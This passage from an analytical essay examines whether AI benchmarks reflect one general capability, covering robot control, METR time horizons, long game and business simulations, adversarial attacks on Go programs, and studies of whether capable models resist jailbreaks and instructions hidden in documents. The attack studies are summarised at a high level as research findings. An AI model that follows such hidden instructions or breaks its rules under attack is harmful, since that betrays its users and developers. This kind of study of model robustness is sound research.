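These results could mean that physical skill is a separate ability that general capability hardly raises, or that it lags because models have had so little of the relevant data and hardware. *Embodied First Exam* cites the roboticist Ken Goldberg's point that robot data are far scarcer than the internet data used to train vision-language models.

The best case for a separate ability comes from tasks that depend on contact and fine coordination. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026) compared Astra with trained robot controllers on the same tasks. On ten simulated tasks, mostly picking up and placing objects, Astra succeeded in 98% of trials and the three controllers in 34% to 36%. On tasks with simulated robot hands, Astra scored only 16.6 out of 100, while a controller trained on 100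 demonstrations per task scored 44.2. When Astra supervised that controller and corrected about 12% of its steps, the score rose to 61.6. Astra evidently had information about the tasks that the controller lacked, but could not move the fingers well enough to use it without the controller.

*Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap. Astra succeeded in only 11.1% of trials on tasks designed to require exact alignment and combined turning and sliding, even though the instructions were simple.

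Yet their other experiments support a shortage of data as the explanation. On five difficult simulated tasks, Astra's success rate rose from 64% to 86% when it received a demonstration as video frames, written steps and a record of the movements. On tasks that depend on touch, adding force readings as text raised success from 14% to 50%, while giving the same kind of information as images raised it only to 30%. The model's parameters stayed the same throughout, so some of its failures came from missing information. Astra is also limited by its speed, which has little to do with either explanation. In Galbot's walking tests, 30 seconds of movement took 250 calls to Astra at about 40 seconds each, or nearly three hours, with the simulation paused during each call.

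A correlation between physical and general scores would be useful, but while robot data are scarce, a low one could mean either that the models lack training data or that physical skill is separate from general ability. A more informative experiment would take 20 or more general models of similar age, train a controller from each on the same robot data, and increase the amount of data in stages. If the shortage of data is the main problem, the correlation with general benchmarks should be high once every model has enough. If physical skill is separate, the gains from more data should be unrelated to general scores, and the correlation should stay low. The tests would have to be hard enough to keep the controllers from all scoring close to 100%, since scores that close together would lower the correlation in either case.

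Establishing that there is one physical ability to separate would also require at least three sets of tasks, with different robots and control software. Some of the tasks should use dexterous hands, because trained controllers beat Astra on those, while a battery made up only of picking and placing would have shown Astra far ahead. Money is not the main obstacle to testing general models directly in simulation. Espinola and colleagues spent $4,936 on 18 configurations, so at the same average cost, testing the 96 in Zhu's table would come to about $26,000, far less than the estimate for persuasion.

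## Long tasks and tests with an opponent

The robot tests end after a few minutes or a few dozen actions, and most benchmark tasks are about as short. Running a business or fighting a lawsuit takes months, and requires keeping track of a goal, learning from mistakes and coping with rivals who are learning too. Researchers have mostly tested length, learning and opposition separately, and the evidence for a broad general factor is strongest for length.

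### How well short tests predict the length of task

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, at which METR expects a model to succeed half the time. METR finds out how long skilled people need for each of more than a hundred software tasks, runs a model on the same tasks, and fits an S-shaped curve relating the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. A three-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the tasks, and the model may finish them in minutes.

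Ho and colleagues compared these horizons with the capability estimates behind the ECI. They picked about 60% of the models in METR's data at random, fitted a straight line from estimated capability to the logarithm of the horizon, and used the line to predict the other 40%. The predictions explained 85% of the variance (an R² of 0.85). The fitted relationship is

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

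where C is capability on their original scale. GPT-4 has a C of 1.60, which gives 3.8 minutes. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, has 2.28, which gives 46 minutes, and GPT-5 has 2.65, which gives three hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists METR's own figures for the three as 4 minutes, 40 minutes and 3 hours. The match illustrates the formula but hardly tests it, since Ho and colleagues probably used some of these models to fit it.

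The combined estimate also predicted horizons better than most single benchmarks. GPQA Diamond alone gave an R² of 0.75, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. We would expect the combined estimate to predict better if the horizon depends on a general factor that each benchmark measures with some noise. FrontierMath did better, at 0.97, but only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a horizon.

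The 0.85 also comes from a small sample. Ho and colleagues say that 13 models is about half the number available for the combined estimate, which implies roughly 26 models in all and about ten in the held-out group. SWE-bench Verified alone had a negative R², meaning it predicted horizons worse than a constant guess at their average would have. This is odd because it consists of software tasks, like most of METR's. Perhaps only a few models had SWE-bench scores, and they were close together in ability. If so, the 0.85 for the combined estimate may depend on the sample including both very weak and very strong models.

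This is a serious concern because capability and horizons have both risen steadily with release date. An R² of 0.85 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.92. Suppose, for illustration, that each measure correlates 0.9 with release date. Controlling for release date would then reduce the correlation between them to (0.92 − 0.9 × 0.9) / (1 − 0.9²), or about 0.6, and they would share about a third of their remaining variance instead of 85%. Results on short tests and longer tasks would still be linked, but much more loosely. Repeating the comparison with the current index would be partly circular, because that index includes METR's horizons.

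The straight line may also be too simple. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for a model rises evenly with the logarithm of the time humans need. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Outside that range, it rose roughly as METR assumes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Under Ho and colleagues' formula, each would take the same gain in capability, about 0.62 units.

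Short tests predict how models handle longer software tasks, at least across several generations of models. But in METR's tasks no opponent tries to make the model fail, and the tasks are nearly all of one kind.

### Why the longest horizons are unreliable

A model's time horizon is easy to estimate when the model solves the short tasks and fails the long ones. It is harder to estimate when the model also solves some of the longest tasks, because there is little data to show where its success rate falls. METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, but Lee notes that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, a thirteenfold range. If horizons double every four months, the faster pace that METR's data suggested from 2024 on, that interval covers about 15 months of progress. METR later estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview and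 warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer.

Estimated horizons for the strongest models depend more on the method of analysis. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical model, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less. When METR (2026) moved to its current set of tasks in January, it also re-estimated only 14 of 33 models, partly because some were no longer available. Correlations between horizons and other tests therefore have to rely on fewer models than the history of the chart suggests, with noisy values for the strongest ones.

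METR has since added harder tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the relevant capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the additions as more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. Models were weaker where the work called for judgement. They were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs for new AI evaluations useful.

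The models did badly on that last task, but because they all scored zero, we can't use it to find out whether judgement belongs to the general factor. That will become possible once some models produce useful evaluations and others don't.

### Long work outside METR's tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often agents working alone succeed at tasks given to them by OpenAI's own researchers. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Even in October, the agents failed more often than not on tasks much shorter than the 12 hours METR had estimated for Claude Opus 4.6 in February.

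In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such data to argue that METR's chart and the forecasts built on it greatly overestimate the length of the real research tasks that AI can handle. The comparison is rough because researchers may give improving agents harder tasks, and a task inside a company can depend on systems and habits that no outsider has written down. But Naam is probably right that the horizon for real research is not as long as the one measured on tidy tasks with automatic checks.

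A shorter horizon on messy work is compatible with a very broad general factor if the models that are better at METR's tasks are also better at OpenAI's. The steady rise at both lengths fits this, but the differences between kinds of work fit less well. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. This 54-point range is far wider than the 11-point gap between the two lengths in October, so length alone seems to be a poor guide to what an agent can do.

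MirrorCode, the benchmark in which models rebuild existing programs, has some of the longest runs on record. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* describes a run that lasted 19 days without human help and cost $2,600. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours, a job that Epoch AI's researchers estimate would take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks. Overall, Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview solved 32%. No model completed any of the largest programs.

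These runs are very long, but the goal never changes, and success means reproducing the original program's output exactly. A model can make steady progress by fixing one mismatch after another. The order of the three models also fits Claude models' tendency to do better at software than their general index would suggest. MirrorCode may therefore measure software skill on longer tasks more than persistence.

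METR has tried a measure that doesn't require a task to have a fixed endpoint. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and a model achieve the same improvement for the same money. The model is cheaper only below that budget. The task was to speed up the training of a small language model, starting from a version that volunteers had already heavily optimised. Human work cost roughly $2,500 per 1% gain. Six models each had up to $10,000 per run, and their horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, GPT-5.5 gained about 1%, and Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5%.

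The newer models did better here as well, which is again consistent with a general factor. But METR has repeatedly found that agents do well on simple, low-budget tasks and fall behind people as the budget grows. An average over short tests doesn't show this, because it measures what a model achieves early and not whether further effort still improves the result.

### Whether models learn from repeated attempts

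Epoch AI built EBR-bench, a benchmark based on the card game *Earthborne Rangers*, to test whether models get better at a difficult game by playing it repeatedly, as people usually do. Each playthrough has 21 objectives, and only the last playthroughs of each run count towards the score.

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reports that, at the launch in July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 showed no improvement over 30 playthroughs and stayed far below an expert's 20 objectives. Newer models scored somewhat higher than older ones, but the gap was there from the start.

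The report explains what went wrong. In this game, damage (called fatigue) removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. An expert takes about 0.6 fatigue per round and gets about 15 rounds a day, while random play takes 3.5 and gets 5.3 rounds. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 took 2.1 and got 7.7 rounds, which is only a quarter of the way from the random number of rounds to the expert's. They also experimented less than a learner should. Players choose among 32 broad types of deck, and two older models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.1, tried four to five times as many decks as Opus 4.8. When Epoch gave models a guide with an experienced player's advice, they gained only 2 to 3.5 objectives.

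Within a few months, GPT-6 Astra reached a perfect score on over half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, according to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a page listing that researcher's reports. Earlier models had used the card but had not identified how strong it was. Epoch AI then banned it because it let players bypass much of the planning that the test was meant to measure. The best of the 13 people whose results Epoch kept had used the same trick, so it was a legitimate way to win. Epoch checked that several other leading models scored about the same without the card. Even so, GPT-6 Astra's result shows that a score on a long test can depend on one discovery.

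Epoch also began to measure learning separately from skill. Its learning score is a model's result after eight practice playthroughs minus its result without practice. In July these scores were about zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives from practice in one setting, and other leading models had gained two or three. Epoch says more capable models take better notes and learn more.

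These figures suggest caution about any skill that looks unrelated to general ability. In July, hardly any model learned at all, so learning scores could not have correlated with anything, and a factor analysis would have found a very low loading. A few months later the best models had started to learn and others presumably had not, so the same test could have loaded quite highly. A learning score is also noisier than an ordinary one, because it is the difference between two results that each contain chance variation, and this noise will also lower its correlations.

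How a system manages memory can matter as much as practice does. When a model's working text gets too long, software replaces older parts with a summary. Summarising earlier raised GPT-5.5's score by 13.3 percentage points and lowered Claude Fable 5's by 11.9, a change of between two and three objectives for each model. An outside auditor praised the game as a test but thought the set-up might hold back models' learning. Epoch accepts that EBR-bench probably doesn't measure the most models could learn.

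Memory also matters in *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game in which one run takes hundreds of decisions. The Decoder's *AI agents win at Slay the Spire 2* reports that humans win 16% of games at the lowest difficulty. In one assessment, leading models won no games. A research group then replaced the growing record of past moves with a short, organised summary for each decision, and its agent won three games out of ten. With a library of stored tactics, it won six out of ten. With ten games each, a gap that size quite often arises by chance, but agents that stored lessons between games also reached higher difficulty levels.

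Epoch AI's SpireClimb benchmark, from October 2026, uses both this game and the original. Leading models could barely win months earlier, but they now win more than 90% of games at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest. The games are very different from exam questions, and such fast progress on an unfamiliar kind of task is evidence for a general factor rather than a set of separately trained skills, unless developers have been training models on such games. But the enemies in these games follow set rules and don't study the player.

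### A simulated business

Vending-Bench, from Andon Labs, which also made Butter-Bench, is closer to an ordinary long campaign. In the original version by Backlund and Petersson (2025), a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine. It finds suppliers, orders stock, sets prices and pays a daily fee, and a full run can take more than 20 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes). The task is difficult because the model has to keep making sensible decisions for months of simulated time, even though no single decision is hard.

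Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with about $2,200 on average over five runs, compared with about $840 for the one person who tried it, but its worst run ended with less money than it started with. Every model had some runs that collapsed. In some of these, the model treated an order as delivered before it had arrived, then behaved more and more strangely. Backlund and Petersson found no clear connection between these collapses and the point at which the model's memory filled up.

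A second version covers a simulated year. Google's comparison from November 2025 gives average final balances of about $5,480 for Gemini 3 Pro, $3,840 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, $1,470 for GPT-5.1 and $570 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic reported about $8,000 for Claude Opus 4.6 a few months later. Newer models earned much more than older ones from the same company, as we would expect if there were a general factor. GPT-5.1 fits badly with that explanation, because it earned less than half as much as Claude Sonnet 4.5 even though Ho and colleagues ranked it at or near the top in capability at about that time. Five models are too few for a useful correlation, and results vary so much between runs of the same model that some of these gaps may be luck.

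### Average performance and a determined opponent

An ordinary benchmark measures average performance over a fixed set of situations, whereas an opponent can choose the situations. Suppose a program wins a game from all but one in every thousand types of position. If each game leads to a type of position at random, the program wins 99.9% of the time. An opponent who knows one of the weaknesses and can steer the game towards it wins every time. If the developers fix half of the weaknesses, the program's average rises to 99.95%, but the opponent can still win every game by using one that remains.

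This has happened in Go, where the freely available program KataGo plays far better than any person. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat KataGo, and it won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. The attacker was not good at Go, and human amateurs could easily beat it, but it won by luring KataGo into serious blunders. The attack also worked to some extent against other superhuman programs, and expert players learned to carry it out without a computer's help.

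The results form a circle in which KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo. If a higher rating means a better chance of winning, no single rating per player can reproduce these results, because KataGo would have to be rated above itself. Elo ratings and the one-dimensional formula behind the ECI both assume that such circles don't occur. This assumption causes little error for tests against a fixed set of questions, but it can fail badly when one player has trained against another.

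The programs were hard to defend. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) tested three kinds of defence: training on hand-made examples of the dangerous positions, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of neural network. Some of the defences stopped the known attacks, but none withstood an attacker newly trained against it. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the old one. Go should be a favourable case for defence, because the rules are simple, the winner is clear and the programs are far stronger than they usually need to be.

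These studies show that a program with very high average performance can still have a weakness that a poor player can exploit. This doesn't mean that strength and resistance to attack are unrelated in general. The studies compare only a handful of programs, all of which play at a superhuman level, and a weak Go program loses to nearly everyone.

### Whether more capable models resist attack better

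The nearest equivalent for language models is an attempt to make a model break its rules or follow instructions hidden in a document. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues (2024) checked whether resistance to such attempts rises with general capability. They measured capability by each model's score on the first principal component of ordinary benchmarks, then correlated it with scores on many safety benchmarks. Robustness tests made of fixed, deliberately misleading questions correlated strongly with capability, but tests of resistance to attempts to break a model's safety rules did not.

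The split makes sense because a misleading question written years ago is still just a difficult question, and a model that reads more carefully will get it right. An attack adapted to a particular model is more like the attacker's play in Go. Scores on the second group of tests also depend on how much a developer has trained the model to refuse, so they reflect willingness as well as ability, as in the persuasion tests.

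The models in that study are now out of date, but experiments from 2025 point in a similar direction. In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, Zou and colleagues analysed a public competition in which people made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI agents to violate their policies. More than 60,000 succeeded. The agents' resistance had only a limited correlation with their size, their capability or the amount of computation they used to think. This is probably the best test of the question so far, because the attackers were real people who could try something else whenever an attempt failed. But with 22 agents, a correlation near zero has a margin of error of about 0.4 either way, so there could still be a moderate link.

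Other results give more support to the idea that capability helps models resist attacks. Zaremba and colleagues, in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, gave two of OpenAI's early reasoning models more time to think and found that many kinds of attack succeeded less often, with some important exceptions. Howe and colleagues, in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, found that larger models were not consistently harder to attack without specific safety training, but that they learned more from each example when trained against attacks.

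The last finding may reconcile the others. General capability seems to make it easier to train a model to resist attacks, but seems to provide little resistance by itself. If so, the correlation between capability and resistance depends on how much effort developers put into defence. If every developer trained equally hard against attacks, stronger models would tend to be more resistant. As long as that effort varies, resistance will partly reflect developers' priorities. This evidence all comes from models of 2025 or earlier, and later models may differ.

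### Tests that combine the parts

The table shows which parts of a long campaign the main tests include. An opponent counts as adaptive if it can change its approach in response to what the model does.

| Test | Length | Learning between attempts | Adaptive opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's software tasks | Up to many hours of human work | No | No |
| MirrorCode | Up to weeks of human work | No | No |
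| EBR-bench | Ten playthroughs of 2–4 hours for a person | Yes | No |
| Vending-Bench 2 | A simulated year | No | Partly: simulated suppliers bargain and may cheat |
| Vending-Bench Arena | A simulated year | No | Yes: other models |
| Social-deduction games | One short game | Usually no | Yes: other models |
| Attacks on Go programs | One game at a time | Only the attacker | Yes |

Vending-Bench Arena comes closest to combining all three. Several models each run a vending machine in the same place, so they compete for customers and can start price wars. A model can also learn from its mistakes over the simulated year, but it gets no second campaign to apply what it learned. Its rivals' goal is to earn money, and they gain little from searching for its particular weaknesses, which is what the Go attacker did to its opponent.

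Arena results are also hard to use in a factor analysis. A model's profit depends on its rivals, so the same model could look strong in one group and weak in another. Every model would need to face the same rivals, and many times, because the outcome of a single simulated year varies so much.

A more complete test would have each model run the same business ten times against the same rival, which could study the earlier rounds. Comparing the first round with the last would measure learning, and comparing results against this adaptive rival with results against one that never changes would measure the effect of opposition. If the adaptive rival hurt the results of the strongest models on ordinary benchmarks much less than those of weaker models, that would be good evidence that the general factor extends to long tasks with an opponent.
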